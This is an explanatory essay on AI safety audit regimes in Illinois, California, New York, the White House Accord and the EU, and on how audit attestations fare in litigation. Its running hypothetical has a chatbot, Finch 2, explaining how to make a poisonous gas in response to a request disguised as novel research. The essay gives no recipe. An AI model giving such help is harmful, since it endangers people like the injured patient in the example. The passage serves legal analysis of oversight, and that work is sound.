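Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires audits of companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The law covers only "catastrophic risk", so it doesn't apply to a chatbot that gives one hospital patient the wrong drug dose. A catastrophic risk is the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage. The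 incident must result from a model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with Section 10 of the Act. That section requires the developer to publish and follow a safety framework covering ten subjects, publish a report on each new model, and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from models it uses internally. The auditor doesn't have to examine whether the developer reports safety incidents or protects whistleblowers, because those duties are in other sections.

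*Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026), which supports the law, calls the audit a modest check of a developer against its own framework. The audit goes a little further, because Section 10 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If Larkmoor announced that Finch 2 could not help anyone make a nerve agent, its auditor would have to consider whether that was true. Larkmoor would have a defence if it had made the statement in good faith and on reasonable grounds.

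The developer chooses and pays the auditor. It can't make the fee depend on the result, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with people who understand the safety of frontier models. An accounting firm could therefore qualify by hiring specialists. The Act doesn't define "financial interest", so it isn't clear whether Pell Ashdown could audit Larkmoor while also selling it advice. The Act also doesn't require auditor rotation, accreditation or the independent re-checks used in the Gujarat experiment.

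The developer must give the auditor all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of everything it has published under the Act. To protect its secrets, the developer can require the auditor to read the materials on the developer's premises and take no notes or copies. An auditor without copies will find it harder to show others later what the opinion was based on. The Act refers only to "materials", not to staff interviews or model testing, so an auditor who wants either should put it in the contract.

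### "Substantially complied"

The auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied" with Section 10, explain any material deviations, assess the developer's internal controls in detail and recommend any needed improvements. The report must also list the people who did the audit and their conflicts of interest, and describe the methods they used and the information they saw. The lead auditor signs it, "certifying the results".

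The Act doesn't define substantial compliance or specify whether assurance must be limited or reasonable. Suppose Larkmoor commits in its framework to running ten tests before every release, then releases five models in a year and completes 49 of the 50 tests. One auditor might accept 98 percent as substantial compliance, while another might refuse to sign because the missing test was the chemical weapons test on the most capable model. As with audits under the EU's Digital Services Act, a relying party will usually learn more from the list of deviations than from the overall finding. However, the auditor decides which deviations are material enough to list.

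### Standards for the auditor

The Act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". In *Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, Bos (2026) told legislators on behalf of the trade association NetChoice that no such standards exist for frontier model safety. Bos argued that there is no agreed method and that nobody licenses or certifies the auditors, so companies could be penalized for not meeting an impossible requirement. NetChoice wanted the state to drop the audit requirement or first study whether it was feasible. It also objected to a ban on "unreasonable" risk and a definition of child safety risk, but neither is in the text the Senate had passed five days earlier.

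TechNet, another industry group, objected that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations". According to WTTW News' *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances*, the Senate's Republican leader had joked at an earlier hearing that nothing in the bill would stop his next-door neighbour from being an auditor. Amendments then added the rules on auditors' competence.

Daniel Didech, the bill's sponsor in the House, answered that specialist firms and the large accounting firms can already do the audits, according to Capitol News Illinois' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*. In *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America’s Strongest AI Safety Bill*, Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, a non-profit that campaigned for the bill, expects developers to use the Big Four accounting firms, or possibly research organisations such as METR and Transluce. The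 NYU center adds that auditors have until 2028 to prepare, and that a legal requirement will encourage them to develop the missing methods. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill.

The corporate law firm Latham & Watkins thinks qualified auditors will be scarce at first. Accountants may not understand AI safety, and safety researchers may lack audit experience or the independence the Act requires.

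NetChoice is right that there is a gap, but it overstates its size. In American accounting, "generally accepted auditing standards" are the rules for auditing financial statements, and separate standards cover examinations of other subjects. An auditor can use these separate standards to check whether Larkmoor ran a test before a release, as it had promised. They help much less if Larkmoor has promised "adequate" safeguards.

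How serious the problem is therefore depends partly on how developers write their frameworks. The NYU center complains that some existing frameworks contain commitments a company can't break, such as "we may also solicit external expert input". The Act gives developers a reason to write more commitments like this. The center suggests that the state's emergency management agency publish non-binding guidance on what an adequate audit involves, and that other states set minimum standards for the frameworks.

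### Who reads the full report

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the emergency management agency and the Attorney General. Either office can ask for access to the report, but that access is also subject to redactions under the Act. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) notes that no state body has an explicit right to the full text.

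Another clause exempts any unredacted audit report in the state's possession from public-records requests. Legislators therefore seem to have expected the state to hold some, yet they didn't require developers to hand them over. The Attorney General could presumably demand the full report in a lawsuit, but the grounds for suing might be in the passages the developer redacted.

A developer can redact the report only to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It can't redact material just for being "confidential business information", although it can cite that reason when it restricts the auditor's note-taking. It must describe what it has removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full report for as long as a frontier model is in use and five years afterwards.

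These rules are also part of Section 10, so next year's auditor must check whether this year's redactions were lawful, and will have the unredacted text. This check is useful but slow, and the auditor may work for the firm that wrote the original report and wants to keep the client.

### What follows from a bad audit

The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The violations the Illinois Act lists include having no audit, making false statements about risk and failing to follow one's own framework, but not receiving a bad audit finding. If Pell Ashdown reports that Larkmoor skipped its chemical weapons test, Larkmoor may owe a penalty for skipping the test, and the report would be useful evidence. But the Act doesn't require Larkmoor to withdraw the model or accept the auditor's recommendations, and it gives private citizens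 no right to sue.

The maximum penalty for a first violation equals 0.2 percent of the annual revenue of the smallest company the audit duty covers. Customers' and insurers' reactions to a published finding might cost a developer more, but the first report might not appear until late 2028 or later. The Act requires developers to hire an auditor every year from 1 January 2028 but doesn't set a deadline for the report.

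### California and New York

California, New York and Illinois use what Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls "the same core regulatory template". California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Neither law requires an audit, but both make large frontier developers publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the measures against them.

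Larkmoor could comply in both states by writing in its framework that it consults outside experts where appropriate. If it wrote instead that an outside team tests every model before release, the state could enforce that promise, since developers must follow their own frameworks. Even then, the hospital would have only Larkmoor's account of the outside team's work, not a conclusion signed by the team. California can impose penalties of up to $1 million, and New York's penalties follow the same scale as Illinois's.

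New York's legislature originally passed an audit requirement. According to the NYU center, it was dropped during months of negotiations in which the industry had a lot of influence.

### Federal proposals

Congress could replace all of these requirements. Two legislators, one from each party, have published a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. According to DLA Piper, the draft would have the federal government license and oversee "independent verification organizations" and require large frontier developers to hire them for audits. Licensing would address NetChoice's complaint that nobody certifies auditors, and the government could revoke a lenient firm's licence. Developers would still hire their own auditors, so the licensing body would have to actively look for leniency. Virginia has ordered its officials to study a similar scheme.

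The White House (2026) has proposed a national policy framework for AI, which Congress hasn't enacted. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) notes that Illinois passed its law despite the administration's strong opposition to state laws that regulate AI developers. If Congress overrode those laws before 2028, the first compulsory audit might never happen.

Illinois can let developers follow a federal law, regulation or guidance document instead of the state's own rules, but only if the federal requirements on catastrophic risk and incident reporting are equivalent and include equivalent independent audits.

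### The White House Accord

President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) describes its steps as voluntary. The companies would set up "robust internal controls", work with an "independent external auditor" who assesses whether the controls are working, and have a board committee review the reports. Trump called the Accord "morally binding". According to the Accord's text, it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time.

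The Accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House statement that followed. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will introduce its controls. By 31 January 2027, each company is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

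The companies will therefore hire auditors a month before they have to settle the standards for the controls the auditors are supposed to assess. That could work well if the auditors help make the standards precise enough to test but don't also design the controls. The board committees may also meet before any auditor has found anything. No date has been set for the auditors to finish, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

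The two documents describe the auditor's job differently. In September the auditor was to assess whether a company's controls worked. In December the White House said the auditor would "monitor model safety", which could mean watching the models themselves. A company such as Larkmoor could say it had met the deadline by hiring either a firm to review its approval procedures once a year, which is the first job, or a team to read its agents' transcripts every day, which is the second.

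A company could perhaps also name an evaluator it already works with. OpenAI has linked its four embedded pilots to the Accord, and Rugaber and colleagues report that the companies were already taking some of the steps in some form. Desai's complaint that the Accord doesn't define who qualifies as an assessor still applies after the December announcement.

The reports go to the company's own board. The published accounts of the Accord and the December statement include no commitment to make them public. According to Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, a company that gets a bad report or misses a deadline faces no penalty. Stan (2026), in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, notes that the task force has no statutory authority, so it could hardly impose one. On 1 January the hospital may learn that Larkmoor's rivals have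 hired auditors, but it will have no attestation to read.

The industry might write the missing rules itself. Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, reports that the task force's chair, Jay Clayton, may let companies set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. It could decide who qualifies as an auditor and what a report must contain. But unless outsiders controlled enough of its board, the audited companies would be writing the rules for their own audits.

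### Self-assessment under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act builds on product safety law, under which a manufacturer shows that a product meets legal requirements before selling it. The Act calls this a conformity assessment and requires it for two groups of high-risk systems. The first is AI in products such as medical devices, where the law covering the product already requires an outside assessment. The second is AI for a list of sensitive uses, including hiring, credit scoring, education and biometric identification.

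For most uses on the list, the developer does the assessment itself, and no outsider has to check it. A company selling software that ranks job applicants, for example, checks its own quality management and technical documents against the Act, signs a declaration of conformity and puts the product on the market. If the hospital used Finch 2, which Larkmoor sells as a general assistant, to rank applicants for nursing jobs, the hospital could become the legally responsible "provider" and have to do the assessment.

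An outside assessor, called a notified body, has to examine AI in medical devices and some other products. It also has to examine biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces, unless the developer has fully applied harmonised standards. These are technical standards that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. If a system meets one, regulators presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers, though they can still investigate and find otherwise. ISO/IEC 42001 isn't a harmonised standard under the Act, so regulators don't presume compliance on the basis of a certificate like Anthropic's.

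For biometric systems, a finished standard makes the legal requirements more precise and lets the developer choose self-assessment. Fewer of these systems may therefore get an outside examination once suitable standards are available.

A notified body, where one is involved, has more power than an Illinois auditor. It can run its own tests if it doubts the developer's, and as a last resort it can demand access to the trained model. If it refuses a certificate, the developer can't lawfully sell the system in the EU. The developer chooses and pays the body but must declare that it hasn't made the same application to another one, and notified bodies must tell one another about refusals. Larkmoor's search for the most lenient of five auditors would be much harder under these rules. The public can't read the assessment, though, and a certificate can last four or five years, which is a long time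 for software that changes every month.

None of these duties apply yet. Those for the listed uses were due to start in August 2026, but the harmonised standards were late, and an amendment that year moved the date to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, the date is now 2 August 2028. Once the duties apply, developers that break them can face fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower cap for small companies.

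### Outside evaluators under the Code of Practice

A different part of the AI Act covers frontier models. It has applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2026. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models, presumed to include any trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, must evaluate them and reduce "systemic" risks. The Act doesn't require them to use an outside evaluator.

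Developers that sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI agree to have qualified independent evaluators test a model for each systemic risk, in addition to running their own tests. A developer can skip the outside tests if the model is similar to, or safer than, one that has already gone through the process, or if the developer searched early and found no suitable evaluator. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Qualified evaluators are scarce enough that some developers may need this second exception, but a half-hearted search would also find nobody.

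The evaluators' reports go to the Commission's AI Office with the developer's own report on the model, and the public may see a summary. The evaluators assess particular risks, not whether the developer has kept to the Code. The developer decides what to do about a bad result, although it has agreed not to release a model whose risks it finds unacceptable. The Commission can then ask questions, run its own evaluation with independent experts, restrict the model or impose a fine.

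The Code is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it in 2025. Signatories can use it to demonstrate compliance, but it doesn't create the presumption of conformity that a harmonised standard would. A company that hasn't signed has to show the Commission in some other way that it complies.

### The regimes compared

| Regime | Who needs an outside examiner | Judged against | Examiner | Who sees the result | After a bad result |
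|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315, from 2028 | Developers above 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | Section 10, including the developer's own framework | Competent auditor without a financial interest, chosen by the developer | State and public, with redactions | Up to $1 million, then $3 million, for the underlying violation |
| California SB 53 and New York RAISE Act | Nobody, but large developers must describe how they use third parties | No audit | No audit | Public sees the developer's description | Penalties only for breaking the disclosure rules or the framework |
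| White House Accord | Six signatories | The company's internal controls, or "model safety" | External auditor, no stated qualifications | A committee of the company's board | No penalty |
| EU AI Act, most listed uses, from December 2027 | Nobody | The Act or harmonised standards | The developer itself | Regulators, on request | No lawful sale until the developer fixes the fault; possible fines |
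| EU AI Act, some biometric systems (December 2027) and regulated products (August 2028) | The developer | The Act, plus any product law | Notified body | Developer; regulators and other notified bodies learn of refusals | No certificate and no lawful sale |
| EU Code of Practice | Signatories with the most capable models, with two exceptions | Particular systemic risks | Qualified independent evaluators | AI Office; sometimes a public summary | Developer decides whether the risk is acceptable; the Commission can step in |

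## What an attestation proves in court

None of these regimes compensates people injured by an AI system, so they have to sue. An attestation then becomes one piece of evidence, which a judge may exclude or a jury may disbelieve.

Suppose that in February 2027 a hospital technician asks Finch 2 how to make a poisonous gas, claiming to be researching a novel, and Finch 2 explains how. The technician releases the gas in a waiting room, where it permanently damages the lungs of a patient, Ruth Adeyemi. The hospital had bought Finch 2 after reading Pell Ashdown's clean report. Adeyemi sues Larkmoor for carelessly selling an unsafe chatbot and Pell Ashdown for auditing it carelessly. Larkmoor offers the report as evidence that it took care.

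Courts settled most of the relevant law in disputes over things like tugboats, company accounts and breast implants, and how they would apply it to an AI audit is largely a guess.

### Getting the report admitted

In an American federal court, Adeyemi can object that the report is hearsay, a statement made outside the courtroom and offered as evidence that its contents are true. Courts usually exclude hearsay because nobody can cross-examine a document. English civil courts generally admit it and let the judge decide how much weight to give it.

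Larkmoor can avoid the objection by offering the report only to show what its managers had read when they kept Finch 2 on sale. The judge would then tell the jury not to treat the report as proof that the refusal rate was 98 percent.

To prove the figure itself, Larkmoor might rely on the business records exception in Federal Rule of Evidence 803(6), which Open Casebook's *803(6) and 902(10): Business Records* reproduces. The exception covers opinions as well as facts. Someone with knowledge must have made the record, or supplied its contents, at about the time of the events, and the business must routinely make and keep such records. The judge can still exclude a record if the other side shows that its source or the way it was prepared is untrustworthy.

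Pell Ashdown writes such reports for a living, which helps them qualify for the business records exception to the hearsay rule. But according to teaching notes from Indiana University, the exception doesn't cover records that a business prepares for outside agencies or litigation. The leading case is *Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943), in which a railway engineer gave a statement two days after a crossing accident and died before the trial. The Supreme Court excluded the statement because litigation wasn't part of the railway's business of running trains. The lower court had described such reports as "dripping with motivations to misrepresent". Harvard Wiki's *Accident Reports* uses that phrase to explain why trustworthiness matters more than routine.

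Pell Ashdown signed its report three months before the gas attack, so the report is in a better position than an audit Larkmoor commissioned afterwards would be. But if Larkmoor's emails show that it wanted the audit mainly to impress juries, Adeyemi will compare the report to the engineer's statement.

Larkmoor could also try to have Pell Ashdown's report admitted as part of the hospital's purchasing file. In *Air Land Forwarders v. United States* (1999), removal companies objected to repair estimates that outsiders had written and the military had kept in its claims files. The appeals court allowed the estimates as evidence, partly because the military had relied on them in its own work. Larkmoor could argue that the hospital relied on the report in the same way.

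### Putting the auditor on the stand

Larkmoor's safest course is to call the lead auditor as an expert witness. Under Rule 702, Larkmoor must persuade the judge that the auditor's opinion will probably help the jury, rests on enough facts, and comes from reliable methods applied reliably to the case. Since *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), judges have also considered whether anyone has tested a method and how often it is wrong.

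AI auditors could have trouble answering that last question, because hardly anyone has measured how many faults an audit misses. A judge might let Pell Ashdown's auditor testify that Larkmoor had counted its refusals correctly, because that is ordinary checking, but not that Finch 2 was safe, because the audit never tested that. On cross-examination, the auditor would have to admit rescoring only 100 of the 2,000 answers.

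Suppose an AI system did the rescoring and nobody at Pell Ashdown can explain its result. Many courts treat only statements by people as hearsay, so the hearsay rule might not apply to the system's output. Rule 702 might not apply either if Larkmoor offers the output without an expert. LexBlog's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* (2026) describes proposed Rule 707 as an attempt to close this loophole. Under the wording in UIC Law Library's *Proposed New FRE 707*, a court would have to find that such output meets Rule 702's tests, unless it comes from a basic scientific instrument.

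Rule 707 isn't law and may never be. Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the judiciary's advisory committee voted 8 to 1 in May 2025 to publish it for comment, with the Justice Department dissenting. A year later the committee declined to advance it. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* estimated in 2026 that any version was more than three years from taking effect. The committee planned a small conference on the draft for autumn 2026. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* says officials are moving towards shelving the judiciary's AI rules project.

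LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reports that the American Bar Association opposes the proposed rule as redundant because judges already apply the expert rules to sophisticated computer analysis. Careful judges probably do, but until the rule passes, a party facing an AI auditor's finding has to persuade the judge to apply them. A signed computation record could help show only that the output is genuine.

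### Passing an audit and taking reasonable care

Once the report is in evidence, the jury has to decide whether Larkmoor took reasonable care. The classic case is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). Two tugs lost their coal barges in a storm off New Jersey because they had no working radios and missed a forecast that sent other tugs into shelter. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand still held the owner responsible, because some precautions are so important that "even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission".

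American courts generally treat following an industry's custom as evidence of care that the jury can reject, and they treat compliance with a safety law much the same way. Medicine is a partial exception because doctors' own customs often set the standard of care. An audit against criteria Larkmoor wrote itself can hardly deserve more weight than a custom a whole industry follows.

How much weight the attestation deserves depends on how closely the audit matches the accident. Pell Ashdown's report says the audit did not test disguised requests, and the technician's request was disguised. Adeyemi's lawyer would read that line to the jury and might add that it told Larkmoor no outsider had tested such requests.

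In a later case, *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Hand put the question of care into algebra. A company is careless if it skips a precaution that costs less than the harm it would prevent, or

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of the harm without it and L the size of the loss. Suppose Larkmoor could have found and fixed the weakness for $300,000, and its engineers saw a 2 percent chance that the weakness would cause $50 million of injuries. The expected loss is $1 million, so Larkmoor should have paid for the fix. A clean audit would excuse it only by giving it good reason to put the chance below 0.6 percent, and an audit that left out disguised requests gives it almost none. Juries don't usually do this arithmetic, but it shows why a broad attestation can be weak evidence about a particular precaution.

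Adeyemi might also claim that Finch 2 was a defective product, in which case Larkmoor's care could matter much less than the chatbot's behaviour. American courts have not settled when software counts as a product. Software does count as one under the European Union's revised product liability rules, which cover products that go on the market after 9 December 2026.

### Laws that would give an audit more weight

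Legislators can strengthen an attestation by giving it legal effect, for example through an affirmative defence or a rebuttable presumption. An affirmative defence lets a company escape liability if it proves certain facts. Under a rebuttable presumption, the court presumes in the company's favour unless the injured person proves otherwise.

| Law or bill | Status | What the company needs | Effect in a lawsuit |
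|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio's data-security statute | In force | A written security programme that reasonably conforms to a recognised framework | Affirmative defence to tort claims over data breaches |
| California SB 813 | Signed; takes effect 1 January 2027 | An audit that follows a standard identified under the law | Relevant but not conclusive |
| Ohio HB 628 | In committee when last recorded, July 2026 | Verification by a licensed organisation | Rebuttable presumption against liability |
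| Colorado's 2024 AI Act | Repealed before it took effect | Compliance with the Act, or a recognised framework and a corrected violation | Presumption of reasonable care, or a defence, against the attorney general only |

Ohio's data-security law, the Ohio Revised Code's *Businesses Maintaining Recognized Cybersecurity Programs*, doesn't require an outside audit. A company that uses the law as a defence has to persuade the court that its cybersecurity programme fits a framework such as the ISO 27000 standards and suits its size and resources. ZwillGen, a law firm, points out that this can be hard to prove and that some of the listed frameworks have no certification process. An attestation could help prove it, but so could the company's own records. The law wouldn't help Larkmoor against Adeyemi, because nobody stole her data.

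Colorado passed a law in 2024 that went further, but its governor signed a replacement on 14 May 2026, weeks before the original was due to start (Morrison Foerster, 2026). The new law focuses on transparency and consumers' rights when software influences important decisions about them. It starts on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by x.AI delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026). Only the attorney general can enforce it. It also voids contract terms that would make someone else pay for a company's own violations (Mondaq, *Colorado Replaces Landmark AI Act*).

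### How California's safe harbour shrank

According to the law firm Pillsbury, the 2025 version of California's SB 813 would have given certified developers an affirmative defence in lawsuits over injury and property damage, unless they caused the harm through intentional misconduct. The bill stalled, and its sponsor, the organisation Fathom, told Axios that it would return with a different kind of legal protection (Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025)).

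The version that came before legislators in June 2026 had no such defence. Committee amendments in July added a much weaker clause, set out in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). In the law as signed in September, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the fact that an audit followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a claim that an AI system caused harm. That is roughly the rule that would have applied under *The T.J. Hooper* anyway.

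The clause refers to the fact of an audit, so Adeyemi could presumably use a bad one. It doesn't mention hearsay, so Larkmoor may still need a witness. The law defines the audits it covers as assessments of internal controls, processes or systems, which might not include how a chatbot answers. The state has until 2028 to set the criteria for designating "independent verification organisations", the specialist auditors central to the scheme, so in February 2027 Larkmoor would probably have no identified standard to point to.

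The scheme is also voluntary. A companion law, AB 1405, requires California to set up a register of AI auditors by 2029 and bars unregistered auditors from doing covered audits from then, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). OpenAI supported both laws. The Business Software Alliance opposed them because it feared a separate Californian regime while national and international standards were still developing.

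### Ohio's presumption against liability

The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 628* is much closer to the original Californian idea. Under the bill, a court would presume that a company isn't liable for an injury if a licensed organisation had verified the company's AI system against the risk that caused the injury. The verification would have to be current when the injury happened.

An injured person could rebut the presumption only with "clear and convincing" evidence, a higher standard than the "more likely than not" usually required in civil cases. Adeyemi would have to prove that Larkmoor did something on a list, such as acting recklessly, misleading the verifier, hiding a newly discovered risk or ignoring a correction that the verifier had ordered. She would also have to prove that this caused her injury. Ordinary carelessness isn't on the list, so the presumption comes close to immunity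 for an honest company. If Larkmoor had told the verifier everything it knew but had carelessly failed to think of disguised requests, Adeyemi would lose.

Under the bill, the attorney general must revoke a verifier's licence if a system it verified causes the kind of harm that verification was supposed to prevent, but can first offer a chance to fix the problem. Verifiers must also show that they are independent of the AI industry.

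Fathom, the law professor Gillian Hadfield and the Ohio Chamber of Commerce testified for the bill in March, according to the Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 628*. The case for a presumption is that few companies will pay for a demanding voluntary audit if it makes no difference in court. Specialists can also update their tests faster than legislators can rewrite a statute, and those tests give a company a clearer target than whatever a jury might later consider reasonable.

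The same reward would make auditors' conflicts of interest worse. Suppose Larkmoor expects to pay $20 million a year in injury claims and verification would defeat three quarters of them. Verification is then worth $15 million a year to Larkmoor, about fifteen times the price of an AAL-2 audit, so it has a strong reason to look for the most lenient verifier in the state. When a verifier makes a mistake, Adeyemi bears the loss. A presumption seems defensible only if someone re-checks the verifiers' work. Revoking a verifier's licence after an injury is a poor substitute, because serious accidents may be rare.

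No state has enacted such a presumption for independently verified AI. FastDemocracy's *License artificial intelligence risk mitigation organizations* had listed no vote on Ohio's bill by July. A pending Minnesota bill would license verification organisations. TechNet, which opposed both SB 813 and the Illinois audits, warned of a patchwork of state schemes with incompatible definitions of best practice.

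### When the audit helps the injured person

An unfavorable audit can hurt Larkmoor more than a favorable one helps it. Suppose an October draft of Pell Ashdown's report warned that Finch 2 answered a third of the disguised requests the auditor had tried informally, and Larkmoor had the passage removed. Adeyemi can offer the draft to show that Larkmoor knew of the danger. The draft isn't hearsay when used this way, because she is proving what Larkmoor had read. Showing that Larkmoor knew makes carelessness easier to prove, and ignoring a known danger to people's lives can justify punitive damages.

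Before trial, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, in a process called discovery. Adeyemi could ask for drafts, working papers, test results and emails about the scope of the audit. She might learn more from these than any relying party could from the attestation. From 2028, she could start with the published list of deviations in an Illinois audit report.

Legal privilege lets a company keep secret its confidential requests for legal advice and, usually, material that it or its lawyers prepared because they expected a lawsuit. The company can't hide a fact by telling it to a lawyer. In *United States v. Arthur Young* (1984), the Supreme Court refused to create a special privilege for auditors' working papers, partly because an independent auditor owes its loyalty to the public.

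Hiring the auditor through a law firm may not protect the report from disclosure. After a data breach at the bank Capital One, a law firm commissioned a report from the security company Mandiant. A federal court ordered the bank to hand it over in 2020, because the bank would have obtained much the same report for business reasons anyway.

Larkmoor therefore has to choose between using the report and keeping the papers behind it secret. If it says that Pell Ashdown prepared the report for ordinary business, the report may qualify as a business record, but Adeyemi can probably see the papers. If it says that its lawyers commissioned the report for litigation, it may keep the papers secret but will struggle to use the report. Courts also dislike a company that discloses the favourable part of an investigation and claims privilege over the rest.

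All this gives companies a reason to avoid audits. A manager who expects an audit to find faults that are expensive to fix might prefer to have no record of them, as some New York employers seem to have preferred not to publish their bias audits. Some American states protect voluntary environmental audits for this reason, but most federal courts have been unwilling to recognise a general privilege for corporate self-criticism.

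A company also takes a risk by not looking for faults. Courts consider what a reasonable company would have known, so if other developers test disguised requests, Larkmoor's ignorance is evidence against it. An adverse finding that Larkmoor fixed promptly would be good evidence of care. A company therefore has the strongest incentive to avoid looking for faults it doesn't intend to fix, which are the ones outsiders most need to know about.

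### Suing auditors for lost money

Adeyemi's claim against Pell Ashdown is harder because she never hired the firm or read its report. Much of the law on such claims comes from cases brought by investors and lenders who lost money.

*Ultramares v. Touche* (1931) concerned an accounting firm, Touche, Niven, that had certified the accounts of Fred Stern, a rubber importer that was actually insolvent. The firm supplied 32 signed copies and knew that Stern would show them to lenders, but not which ones. Ultramares lent Stern money, lost it, and sued the firm. New York's highest court rejected the negligence claim. Judge Benjamin Cardozo feared exposing accountants to "liability in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". The court let Ultramares pursue a fraud claim, which can cover an auditor who certifies accounts without genuinely believing them.

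Many American states now let a limited group of people sue an auditor for negligence if the auditor knew they would use the report for a particular purpose. New York still requires a closer link between the auditor and the person relying on the report.

England's leading case is *Caparo v. Dickman* (1990). Caparo bought shares in an electronics company, Fidelity, then took it over, and alleged that the audited accounts showed a profit of £1.3 million when Fidelity had actually made a loss. The House of Lords held that the auditors owed Caparo no duty of care as an investor. The law required the audit so that shareholders could supervise the company together, not to help anyone decide whether to buy shares.

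The hospital has a stronger claim than Caparo did if it is one of the customers listed in Appendix A, because Pell Ashdown addressed its report to them and so knew who would rely on it and roughly why. If the audit was careless, the hospital might recover the price of a useless chatbot, but an insurer that found the report online would probably recover nothing.

### Suing auditors for injuries

Courts have been more willing to hold a certifier liable when somebody gets hurt. Zayda Hanberry bought shoes that carried *Good Housekeeping* magazine's seal, slipped on a vinyl floor and sued the publisher. In *Hanberry v. Hearst* (1969), a California appeals court let her claim for negligent misrepresentation proceed. The magazine had told readers it satisfied itself that the products were good, and it profited from their trust. The court rejected her strict liability claim, so she still had to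 prove that the publisher had been careless.

Hanberry said that she had relied on the seal. Adeyemi relied on nothing, but American courts sometimes allow a claim by a person whom someone else's reliance foreseeably endangered. Adeyemi would argue that the hospital installed Finch 2 because of the report and that patients would obviously be the ones harmed. Her claim would be stronger in England if the judges followed *Perrett v. Collins* (1998), in which the Court of Appeal held that an inspector who had approved a home-built aircraft owed a duty of care to a passenger injured in it. However, the aircraft couldn't lawfully fly without approval, whereas Larkmoor was free to sell Finch 2 without an audit.

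Even if Pell Ashdown owed a duty of care, Adeyemi would have to prove that it breached that duty. That would require showing either that a competent auditor would have insisted on testing disguised requests instead of just disclosing the gap, or that Pell Ashdown had seen a warning and ignored it.

The breast-implant litigation depended on a similar question. The French manufacturer PIP filled implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved gel, and later went bankrupt. TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, had certified PIP's quality system. TÜV visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with notice. Elisabeth Schmitt, a German woman who had her implants removed, sued TÜV.

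In 2017, the EU's Court of Justice held in case C-219/15 that a notified body had no general duty to make surprise visits, test the devices or examine the manufacturer's business records. But if the notified body had evidence that a device might not comply, it had to take all the steps needed to find out. The court left it to national law to decide when a careless notified body must pay patients, and Germany's highest civil court then rejected Schmitt's claim.

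French courts were stricter. In 2018 the country's highest civil court overturned a judgment that had favoured TÜV, and in 2021 the Paris court of appeal found TÜV negligent. One issue was whether TÜV should have noticed that PIP was buying an amount of approved gel that didn't match the number of implants it made. An AI auditor could face the same criticism if it failed to notice that a developer's chips had done far more computation than the declared models required.

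These rulings concerned the same certifier and the same fraud, yet patients had more success in French courts than in German ones. An AI auditor whose report circulates in several countries can't rely on one court's view of its duties to protect it in another. Capping its liability in the contract with Larkmoor won't solve the problem either, because Adeyemi never agreed to the cap.

Californian business groups have argued that AI auditors should face legal consequences for negligence. Liability would partly offset the pressure to please clients, but too much could leave nobody willing to do audits. If a $500,000 audit carries a 1 percent chance of a $50 million judgment, the expected cost equals the whole fee. The auditor might respond by testing more, or by narrowing its conclusion until it covers almost nothing.

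### False claims about certification

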